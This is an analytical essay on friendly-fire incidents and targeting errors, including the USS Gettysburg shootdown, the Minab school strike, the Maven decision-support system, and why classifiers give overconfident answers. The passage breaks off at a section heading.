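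The investigators' account is less specific. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team in the combat information center believed they were cruise missiles. The leading jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and the other was about five nautical miles behind at 5,000 feet. Like an attacking missile, an aircraft coming in to land on a carrier is low and heading for the ships, but 300 knots is slow for a cruise missile. The leading crew had also already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so people on the *Truman* knew that this aircraft was coming in to land.

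The leading crew saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone or a missile, until the weapon turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion, then a second launch. Their pilot lit the afterburners and considered ejecting, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

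### When silence carries no information

Modern American jets answer IFF queries in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. The British Tornado shot down in 2003 probably had a faulty transponder, whereas the fault on the *Gettysburg* was in the ship's equipment and software. A broken transponder endangers the aircraft that carries it, but a ship that cannot process replies may fail to recognise any friendly aircraft near it. This may be why the *Gettysburg* targeted three jets in one night.

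The faults were intermittent, which made them harder to notice. The investigators listed old IFF data that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that the software failed to match with tracks. Shukla reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 "casualties" (equipment failures) a day in the preceding week. Five failures and resets occurred in the last five hours, about twice that rate.

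Nobody reported those five failures to the strike group, although its standing orders required fully working IFF on every American ship. The Navy's formal definition of a casualty may help explain this. It covers faults that the crew cannot fix within 48 hours and that affect the ship's main mission. A ship could hardly have eleven new faults of that kind every day, so the word must have had a looser meaning in the log. A crew that clears each fault with a reset can easily treat it as a nuisance, even when the faults together show that the system is unreliable.

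The new shift did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). WVTF (2025), a public radio station, reported that some of those on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours, so fatigue may also have contributed. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

This belief affects how a crew interprets a missing reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile before the ship sends a query. A missile never replies. If the ship's IFF equipment works and friendly jets fail to answer only 2 percent of the time, silence raises the probability of a missile from 50 to 98 percent. If the equipment has failed, the ship receives no reply in either case, and the probability stays at 50 percent. If the equipment fails half the time and nobody knows whether it is working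 now, the correct figure is about 66 percent, but a crew that assumes it is working will act as if the figure were 98 percent.

The display could have reduced this error by distinguishing "no reply" from "IFF not working", though only if the software could detect its own fault. The crew could also have tested the system on an aircraft they knew to be friendly, such as their own helicopter, which was close to the ship. If its Mode 5 reply had failed to appear, they would have had reason not to rely on the lack of replies from the jets. A successful test would have been weaker evidence, because an intermittent fault can return a minute later.

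### Other evidence that the jets were friendly

Other systems besides IFF should have identified the jets. Aircraft on Link 16 regularly transmit their own position and identity. The ship also had Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines raw radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one picture. Both networks had known problems on the *Gettysburg*. Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, so that evening's long outage alone does not explain why the jets' position reports failed to identify them.

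Eyer's explanation, in Station HYPO, is that three kinds of message got stuck in the part of Aegis that handles identification: Link 16 position reports, Mode 5 replies, and reports from the electronic warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. One operator recognised a jet this way but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message never got through. Eyer also writes that CEC was down and that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at the time. In Shukla's chronology, the aircraft had working data links when they took off. It is therefore unclear whether the ship failed to process the jet's position reports or never received any.

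If Eyer is right about the stuck messages, the crew also risked treating three systems' failure to report a friendly aircraft as three independent pieces of evidence. Three systems that each miss a friendly jet 2 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, will all miss the same jet about 8 times in a million. But a single software fault that blocks all three will make them miss it together whenever the fault occurs, and an operator cannot tell from the screen which of these has happened.

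The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Eyer writes that at least one person on the carrier announced over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it often or forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. The *Vincennes* crew had likewise not acted on an officer's suggestion that their target might be an airliner.

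### Seven days out of 45

Crews can sometimes make up for bad equipment if they know one another's habits and plans, but the *Gettysburg*'s crew had had little chance to learn them. One strike group official told the investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration." Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had joined it in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shootdown.

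The cruiser also took no part in planning that night's strikes. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the zones that missiles and fighters would share. Members of the air wing could not remember anyone from the air and missile defence command attending the rehearsal. The watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The cruiser's captain was surprised when commanders gave strike jets a defensive role and called his superiors to voice concern.

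A return plan matters most when IFF fails. If the watch had known which aircraft were still out and what route they would take home, two tracks descending towards the carrier would have had an obvious innocent explanation. Cold War safe corridors worked this way.

Shukla also blames the division of command. An officer on the carrier controlled the fighters while the cruiser controlled the missiles, so the people who fired were not responsible for knowing where the jets were. He argues that one authority should control both airspace and air defence. This would probably have given the cruiser a better plan, but that authority would still have depended on the cruiser's crew to report their faulty IFF, which they had not done.

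### The rule about aircraft not identified as friendly

The best public account of the rule in force comes from Eyer. He writes in Station HYPO that the group was under "Air Warning Red", meaning it was under attack, and that in this situation its ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This is the same standard as weapons free, the loosest weapons control status. Eyer had commanded ships of this type, but he was not there, and the published investigation is heavily redacted.

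According to Eyer, a safeguard can still stop a launch under that rule. The ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before it fires any missile, and the system blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. This protects friendly aircraft only when IFF works, because the ship is free to fire if the reply never reaches the software. If the system instead required positive evidence that a target was hostile, a fault would leave the ship unable to shoot at a real missile that it had not recognised.

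A stricter rule might not have saved the jets. Shukla reports that the *Gettysburg* fired in self-defence. The captain's team thought the tracks were missiles, and a crew that believes a missile is coming at its ship may fire under any weapons control status. A stricter rule would have helped only if it had made the crew test that belief, for instance by comparing the tracks' speed with that of the missiles they had seen earlier that night.

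The investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, including the condition of his own equipment, and did not treat the lack of a friendly reply as decisive. Whatever the redacted rules permitted, the Navy expected a captain to consider more than how the display labelled an aircraft.

### Stopping an engagement already begun

About 40 seconds passed between the two launches. At 23:25 the strike group's military lawyer saw "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, where the display had earlier shown an enemy cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders recognised the danger it was too late to save the leading jet.

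For almost five minutes, the strike group's battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop firing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes confusion about what the cruiser was firing at, calls to cease fire that people ignored or did not hear, and conflicting information given to the aircrews.

In American air defence doctrine, the order "cease fire" prevents new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires crews to stop missiles in flight if that is technically possible. Crews can often do this with the SM-2, the missile that the *Gettysburg* used, because most versions need the ship to illuminate the target with a radar beam during the final approach. A prompt "cease fire" could have prevented the second launch, but saving the leading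 jet would have required a "hold fire" within seconds of the first launch.

The strike group worked by "command by negation", which let the cruiser act on its own judgement unless a superior overruled it. This is fast, and a group facing cruise missiles needs speed. But a superior can overrule a mistake only after noticing it, and the staff on the carrier did not know that the cruiser's IFF was faulty. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults should have led to tighter control.

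Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to expect, since he was on another ship and had less than a minute. The five minutes of silence are harder to excuse, because the *Gettysburg* had targeted a third jet and its own helicopter was still in the air. Nobody had told the helicopter's crew about the engagement, and the flash of the first launch had flooded their night-vision goggles as they approached the deck.

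A general order to stop firing would have carried some risk, because the Houthis had been attacking for hours and another missile might have been on its way. An order to stop engaging one specified track would have let the ship keep defending itself against everything else. To give that order, someone on the carrier would have had to match the pilot's voice to the cruiser's track number, and the controllers guiding that pilot in were best placed to do so.

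### The captain, the admirals and the software

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had low awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators faulted crew members throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns.

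The Navy's verdict on the *Gettysburg*'s captain is much harsher than the one on the captain of the *Vincennes*, who the official inquiry found had acted prudently on what he was told. Both captains' teams gave them a false picture while correct information was available elsewhere. But the Navy judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain partly on what he could have known and fixed beforehand, including the state of his equipment and the skill of his crew.

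He left the ship in January 2025. Some reports say the Navy "relieved" him, a word that usually suggests dismissal, but The Washington Times reported that he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not published the details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame and wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's poor equipment and limited proficiency.

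A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not just on cruisers, TWZ reported. The fighting around the Red Sea, which involved more than 30 American warships, had exposed several faults in the Aegis software. By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting IFF and other Aegis deficiencies, and the work was still going on. That is less than the Navy's $60 million valuation of another F/A-18F, which the *Truman* lost in a landing accident in May 2025.

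Eyer makes a more serious charge, that the Navy's engineers rushed the software's delivery and did not tell the ship's crew about its known faults. The officials' statements support his claim that there was a widespread fault, but they do not show who knew about it before the shootdown. The *Gettysburg*'s crew knew that their IFF kept failing, and they could have warned the strike group even if nobody had told them the cause.

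The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Shukla writes that the shootdown led to much less flying and more restrictive air defence procedures. Commanders had likewise tightened control of the Patriot batteries after the 2003 losses. Such restrictions protect aircraft immediately, but they weaken the defence somewhat and do not repair the IFF.

### How far the automation was to blame

The investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. This is an unusual form of automation bias. In the Tornado case, the crew believed a missile symbol displayed by the Patriot software. On the *Gettysburg*, the software failed to show that the jets were friendly, and as far as the published findings show, people themselves then concluded that they were missiles.

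A fully automatic ship with the same faulty IFF and an instruction to destroy anything not identified as friendly would also have fired. The crew had access to information that such a ship might have lacked, including voice radio and the knowledge that aircraft were landing nearby, but did not use it in time. A crew with no automation would have struggled to tell jets from missiles at night. The case supports a narrower criticism of automation, that the system did not make its failures obvious to the people who depended on it.

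Comparing shootdowns by warships with those by pilots would help show how much depends on a warship's software. The 2026 war with Iran produced possible examples of shootdowns by pilots, but the evidence about them is still limited.

### Kuwait and Hormuz

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, in the early weeks of that war. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, counts all three as losses to friendly fire. Press reports said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired at them, but this is less certain than the losses themselves, and the explanation depends heavily on whether it is true.

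If the reports are right, a Kuwaiti pilot made the mistake or carried out someone else's, and may have repeated it, as the *Gettysburg*'s crew did. The pilot would have been under Kuwaiti orders, so the looser American rules of engagement that Hegseth praised that month could not by themselves explain the shots. It would matter more whether the Kuwaiti jet could read American encrypted replies, whether it was receiving the coalition's tracks, and whether a controller on the ground had already called the F-15Es hostile.

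The latest case is an American F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and was in good condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that investigators suspected friendly fire, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*. A day later, on 6 December, US Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

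Central Command added that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had just launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area. A full investigation has begun. Slayton reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. The pilot may have ejected to escape an approaching missile, as the first *Gettysburg* crew did.

"Incorrect targeting" could describe two different errors. The other aircraft's crew may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian drone or missile. Or they may have identified a drone and then locked on to the F-16 by mistake, perhaps because it was chasing the same drone. Better IFF would help with the first error, but a crew that has already identified the drone may not think to send another IFF query. To prevent the second error, they would need to check just before firing that the weapon is following the object they identified.

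Neither case is good evidence that people identify aircraft better or worse than machines do. Fighter pilots also depend on radar, IFF and data links, and a pilot looking at a distant target at night may know no more about it than a cruiser's crew would. If the investigations confirm that pilots fired, they will show that a friendly aircraft can be in danger even with no Aegis or Patriot system nearby. Whether automation contributed depends on what the pilots' displays showed.

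### The opposite error: Tower 22

A force that has just shot down its own aircraft has a strong reason to hesitate the next time. The danger of hesitating became a public issue after a drone killed three American soldiers on 28 January 2024 at Tower 22, a small outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border. Officials first suggested that the defenders might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one due back at about the same time.

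Defenders who expect a friendly drone may let an enemy one through. The *Gettysburg*'s crew made the opposite mistake when they thought that all their aircraft had landed and took returning jets for missiles. In both cases people treat the schedule as evidence of identity, and it misleads them when it is wrong or when an enemy happens to arrive at the expected time.

The Washington Post later reported a different cause for Tower 22. According to an early military assessment it cited in February 2024, the outpost had probably failed to detect the drone because it was flying so low. The outpost also lacked weapons that could shoot a drone down and relied on electronic jamming. If that assessment is right, the defenders had no track to identify, so Tower 22 is not a case of mistaken identity and no change to the rules on unknown aircraft would have saved the soldiers.

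## The Minab school, 2026: a civilian building left on a target list

Air defence crews have seconds or minutes to identify a moving object, but analysts usually identify a building months or years before anyone attacks it. They study satellite photographs and intelligence reports, then enter the building's location and category in a database from which war planners later choose targets. The missile flies to coordinates, so even a perfectly aimed one destroys whatever is there when it arrives.

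This gives people far more time than the crew of the *Vincennes* had, but mistakes can last much longer. Unlike a radar track, which drops out when the echoes stop, a database entry for a building stays the same until someone edits it, even if nobody has looked at the building for ten years.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American records still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base.

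### The strike and the number of dead

The attack took place on a Saturday, an ordinary school day in Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the first weeks of the war, puts it between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., with 170 to 264 pupils present. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

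Just Security counts three missiles. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least two, which hit the school and a pharmacy next to it.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 pupils, and that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Airwars also reports at least 157 killed, and 95 wounded. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead. UN human rights experts gave at least 168 in a July letter to the US government, published by OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights office. The highest figure, 175, came from Iran's ambassador to the UN, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The best figure is probably 157, because the UN mission and Airwars had more time than those who counted in March.

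President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) was reporting that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. On the same day, Ali and Stewart (2026) gave outdated targeting data as the likely reason for the strike. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said only that the inquiry had "correlated" the attack with an American missile.

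### How the label outlived the base

The database entry for the building had once been accurate, as satellite images from 2013 show it inside the naval compound. According to Just Security, a fence went up between the building and the rest of the compound over the next three years, the watchtowers came down, and the site gained three entrances for the public. It also acquired blue and pink walls and a painted sports field. A Washington Post analysis of the imagery, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The school also had an online presence for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

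| Date | The site | The American target database |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the naval compound | Lists it as military |
| 2013–2016 | A fence and new entrances separate it from the base | No change |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | No change |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes changes at the site | No change, because the note is in another system |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the other buildings | No change |
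| 28 February 2026 | Pupils are in class | Still lists it as military |

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, supplied the label. Officers at Central Command reportedly produced coordinates for the strike from the agency's data without checking the label against recent images.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. A planner who opened the building's entry in that database would therefore not have seen the note. What the analyst had concluded is less clear. Senator Kaine wrote in a July letter to the defence secretary, published by his office (2026), that American intelligence had warned that the school should come off the target list, but The Decoder describes only a report of changes.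 A new fence and a gate are a reason to look again, but they don't by themselves show that a building is a school.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said in July that officials had also been warned more generally to re-verify old intelligence before using it, and had skipped this for expediency. Analysts could not update all the entries before the war began. One source said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info". If CNN's sources are right, officials had accepted a known risk across the whole list, but as far as is publicly known, only the 2019 note concerned Minab specifically.

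One more check should have followed just before the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that reviewers usually look over each target in the last 24 to 48 hours, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones. The comparison would have revealed the fence, but a reviewer had to notice something odd before requesting it. Someone looking only at a recent image of a walled building beside a naval base, labelled as military, had little reason to do so. It is not known whether anyone requested the comparison.

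American doctrine also puts a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated DIA label could not have found the error. An analyst, a planner, a lawyer and a commander may all have approved the target, but if they all relied on one database entry, their four approvals gave little more assurance than one. The *Gettysburg*'s crew faced a similar problem if, as Eyer believes, one software fault had cut off several sources at once.

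Old data had caused this kind of error before any AI was involved. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in the 2010s to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Defense One (2026) reports that Google did the early work but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and that the data company Palantir took over.

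Maven is a decision-support system that combines satellite imagery, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. Users plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which Albergotti reports reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The software can suggest targets, rank them and work out details such as fuel and munitions. It also includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which scans and summarises documents.

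*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to pick out top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 in the first month. The Decoder writes that Claude, one component of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One cautions against calling the whole system Claude. These accounts don't show which component, if any, handled the entry for the school.

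A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have had much longer than that to check the school, because many people work on a target list and they can start weeks earlier. The pace matters more because it leads to more errors. If 99.9 percent of the entries on a list are right, which would be very good for records that go back decades, a force that attacks 1,000 of them should still expect to hit one wrong building, and a force that attacks 13,000 should expect to hit 13. A slower campaign with the same error rate would make fewer mistakes in its first month, and it could stop to correct the list after the first mistake.

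Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses such systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Other former officials thought the software had largely worked as designed, and that the people behind it may not have been able to keep up.

### Three accounts of the software's part

In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought the naval base was probably a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades. They said AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than human analysts, and a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet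 search would have revealed the school.

The last part of this is true only of software set to look at new images or search the internet. A program that takes its targets from the database would repeat the database's mistake. Just Security raised this possibility in the same month. If Maven had taken in the old DIA codes unchecked, it would not have created the error but might have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". At the time, officials said that an AI targeting system was unlikely to be the cause.

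Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, gave AI a larger role. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises their findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. That title overstates the findings, since AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon itself has published nothing. But Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

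David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also made the final decision themselves, so it matters what the person could see. If the screen showed a military building and a recommendation but no date, approving the strike added no evidence about what the building was.

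These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. An analyst labelled the building correctly, but the label went out of date and nobody changed it. Maven may then have proposed the building as a target because of that label, and a person approved the strike. The old label could have led to the attack even without Maven, as an old map did in Belgrade, and there is no reason to think Maven would have proposed an elementary school if the label had been corrected. The outdated label was therefore the more basic fault, and the question about Maven is whether it replaced a check that would have caught the error.

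On that question Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than Albergotti's. Both groups were anonymous, but Bloomberg's worked on the review and spoke six months later. "Overreliance" could mean that planners took Maven's recommendation as a sign that somebody had already verified the target, which would be automation bias. It could also mean that their superiors decided to let software do checks that used to take analysts hours. That would be a staffing decision, and warning individual planners to be more sceptical would do little about it.

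Some critics have cited Maven's accuracy instead. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this kind of software. They also measure how well a program recognises objects in images, whereas at Minab the database had already classified the building and nobody seems to have checked the images again.

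### What the unpublished review has to settle

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. It expected the investigation to take months and to include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In July, an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Senator Kaine asked for answers by 14 August, including who still had to approve the report. The report was still unpublished in late October.

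Central Command is in an awkward position because its own officers developed the target and it now holds the report on how they did so. The delay may have ordinary causes, such as classified material or a legal review. But much of what is publicly known comes from anonymous officials, who may each have an interest in blaming another office or the software.

A full report could answer several specific questions:

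- Did Maven recommend the school building itself, or the naval base as a whole?
- Could the people who approved the strike see when someone had last verified the entry?
- Who decided to go ahead without re-verifying old entries, and did that person know how many there were?
- Did anyone compare old and new images of the site?
- Did anyone learn what the first missile had hit before the others arrived?

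The last of these depends partly on the number and timing of the missiles. If they were all in the air at once with fixed coordinates, the crew that launched them could have done little without an order to divert or abort. If minutes passed between launches, someone may have had a chance to stop the later ones.

### A reasonable mistake or a reckless one

The duty to verify a target requires more of planners than of a missile crew, because planners have more time. Just Security argues that the United States probably breached this duty. The data on the building were years out of date, and checking them would have been highly feasible because the building was fixed, American forces could observe it freely, and anyone could see the change in unclassified images.

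The defence would be that this was an honest mistake, because the American standard depends on good-faith belief. Just Security reads the standard as also requiring the belief to be reasonable, and the disagreement is over reasonableness. A planner who trusts an official database may be acting reasonably, because no planner can investigate every entry. But the military as a whole had the 2019 note and, by CNN's account, the warnings about old data. The belief looks much more reasonable for the planner alone than for the organisation that supplied the label.

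Just Security also argues that failing to verify a target is itself a violation, whatever the target turns out to be. Under this reading, establishing a violation does not require proving what anyone believed about the school.

Calling the strike a war crime is harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects. Just Security concludes that an error from a stale database falls well short of that if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because a service member can commit it through negligence alone, though prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person.

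The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached a more severe conclusion in September, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable". The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it had no American account of the targeting process to test.

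*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) explains that the mission attributed the strike to a reckless failure to verify the target. This charge differs from the one Just Security considered. Recklessness requires going ahead despite being aware of a serious risk, but it does not require knowing that the building was a school. Amnesty International (2026) had made a similar argument in March, conditional on the facts supporting it.

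CNN's report is therefore important to the legal question. If officials knew that many entries were too old to trust and attacked without checking them, recklessness is a serious possibility. If they honestly thought that someone had checked the list, the mistake was probably negligent. Just Security published its analysis months before CNN's report. Its conclusion about intent would still hold in light of that report, but its description of the strike as an error might not.

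The word "indiscriminate" is also difficult to apply here. People usually associate it with unguided rockets or the bombing of a whole district, but in this case a precise weapon seems to have hit exactly the building planners had chosen. The mission's reasoning is stronger if an attacker who does not find out what a building is has not directed the attack at a military objective. Rona thinks the mission could have argued its case more fully to make it convincing. Amann and Dannenbaum, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (November 2026), treat the breach of the law as a separate question from accountability for it.

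The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why Iranians would put a school next to a military facility. Amnesty called on Iran to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Iran may deserve criticism for the school's location, but that location did not make the school a legitimate target. The school's proximity to the base also gave American planners a reason to take more care, since even a strike correctly aimed at the base would have endangered the pupils. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted investigators to ask whether those responsible should have known that the school would be full before midday.

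At a briefing in March, Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school that soldiers use in this way can lose its protection. But if the preliminary inquiry is right, this cannot explain the attack on the Minab school, because the planners did not think they were attacking a school.

### Fewer people and more software

Bloomberg's sources listed staff cuts among the causes, and Erfan describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection office as "gutted". Wes Bryant, who used to advise the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence on precision warfare, listed in Newswav the questions nobody had asked about the school: whether it was still a military target, whether civilians were inside, and what to do about them if so.

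The cuts plausibly made the error more likely, though the link is not proven. The wrong label stayed in place for about a decade, including years before the cuts, so a fully staffed office might not have found it. Extra staff would have helped most in the weeks before the war, when analysts were running out of time to update old entries.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). At the time of these changes, the United States had still not officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

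Using AI for this makes some sense. Comparing thousands of old images with new ones is slow, dull work for people, and software can do it for every entry instead of only those a reviewer finds suspicious. At Minab, it could have found a fence, new entrances, a painted sports field and a public listing. Checking every entry would remove the circular step in the old procedure, in which someone had to notice a change before the software looked for one.

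It would do this only if the software used evidence from outside the target database. A language model that summarises the existing file on a building will repeat the old label, probably in fluent and confident prose. The 2019 note would also have remained inaccessible unless someone connected the tool that held it to the other tools. Making that connection needs no AI, and it would pass on what American analysts already know.

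The software would also create work for analysts. Suppose a list has 20,000 entries and 400 of the buildings have changed use (the figures here are invented). A program that detects 90 percent of the changes finds 360 and misses 40. If it also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the unchanged buildings, it flags another 980. Analysts then have 1,340 cases to examine, nearly three-quarters of them false alarms. If there are too few analysts, the queue grows until someone starts approving flagged targets in bulk. The 40 missed buildings may be in more danger than before, because they are now marked as verified by AI.

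There is little evidence yet that AI in targeting protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars of early American use of Maven in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the system had reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. Maven may not have caused the rise, since the United States also carried out more strikes there in those years. Software designed to remove targets from a list instead of adding them might still protect civilians.

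For a building like the school, the default for unchecked entries matters most. Under the old arrangement, they remained targets. Central Command could instead give each label an expiry date. After that date, the building would be classed as unknown, and planners could not attack it until a named person had confirmed its use from recent evidence. The same rule could cover every entry that the software flags.

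Under this rule, the first wave of strikes would leave out some real targets, and boats or missiles at a base might be gone by the time an analyst had cleared it. A Patriot crew could not work under such a rule. But the United States and Israel chose the date this war began, and the school building had stood in the same place for more than ten years.

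## What a classifier does with an object it was not trained on

Software that compares old and new pictures of a building, or names the type of aircraft behind a radar echo, usually contains a learned classifier. Instead of writing rules for it, developers show it thousands of labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It then works well on objects that resemble the examples. A force at war will also use it on objects that don't, and its answers for those look just as definite on the screen.

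### From an image to a score

A neural network can be trained to sort radar images into three classes: airliner, fighter and helicopter. It receives each image as a grid of numbers, which its layers combine into a shorter list of numbers called features. These capture whatever patterns helped to tell the training examples apart. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. A formula called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total, so the final scores are positive and add up to 100 percent.

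Suppose an aircraft gets raw scores of 2 for airliner, 5 for fighter and 1 for helicopter. Softmax turns these into about 94 percent for fighter, 5 percent for airliner and less than 2 percent for helicopter. Suppose a second object resembles none of the three and gets −8, −5 and −9. Softmax again gives about 94 percent for fighter, because it uses only the differences between the raw scores. It discards how low they are overall, which was a hint that none of the classes fitted. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026), a paper on choosing which examples people should label, gives this reliance on differences as the reason softmax scores are overconfident, especially for objects unlike the training data.

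A closed-set classifier is built on the assumption that every object belongs to one of the classes it was trained on. If its classes are airliner, fighter and helicopter and it is given a weather balloon, it still divides 100 percent of the probability among those three. It cannot label the balloon "unknown", whereas an operator can give a track that label on a NATO display.

Open-set recognition does not assume that every object belongs to a class in the training data. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), a paper on identifying drones by their radio signals, formally defines the task. The test data include classes that are absent from the training data, and the classifier must name the familiar classes correctly and return "unknown" for all the others.

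Developers cannot collect examples of everything, so a class called "other" will always be incomplete. A common alternative is to measure how far a new object lies from the known classes. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) records the average features of each known drone type and how widely they vary. It rejects a signal as unknown if its distance from the nearest type is more than three standard deviations above the usual distance for that type. If the distances follow a bell curve, this rule wrongly rejects only about one in 700 signals that belong to the type. The rule does not limit how many unfamiliar drones are accepted as known, because that depends on how much their features differ from those of the known types.

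### When a score is a probability

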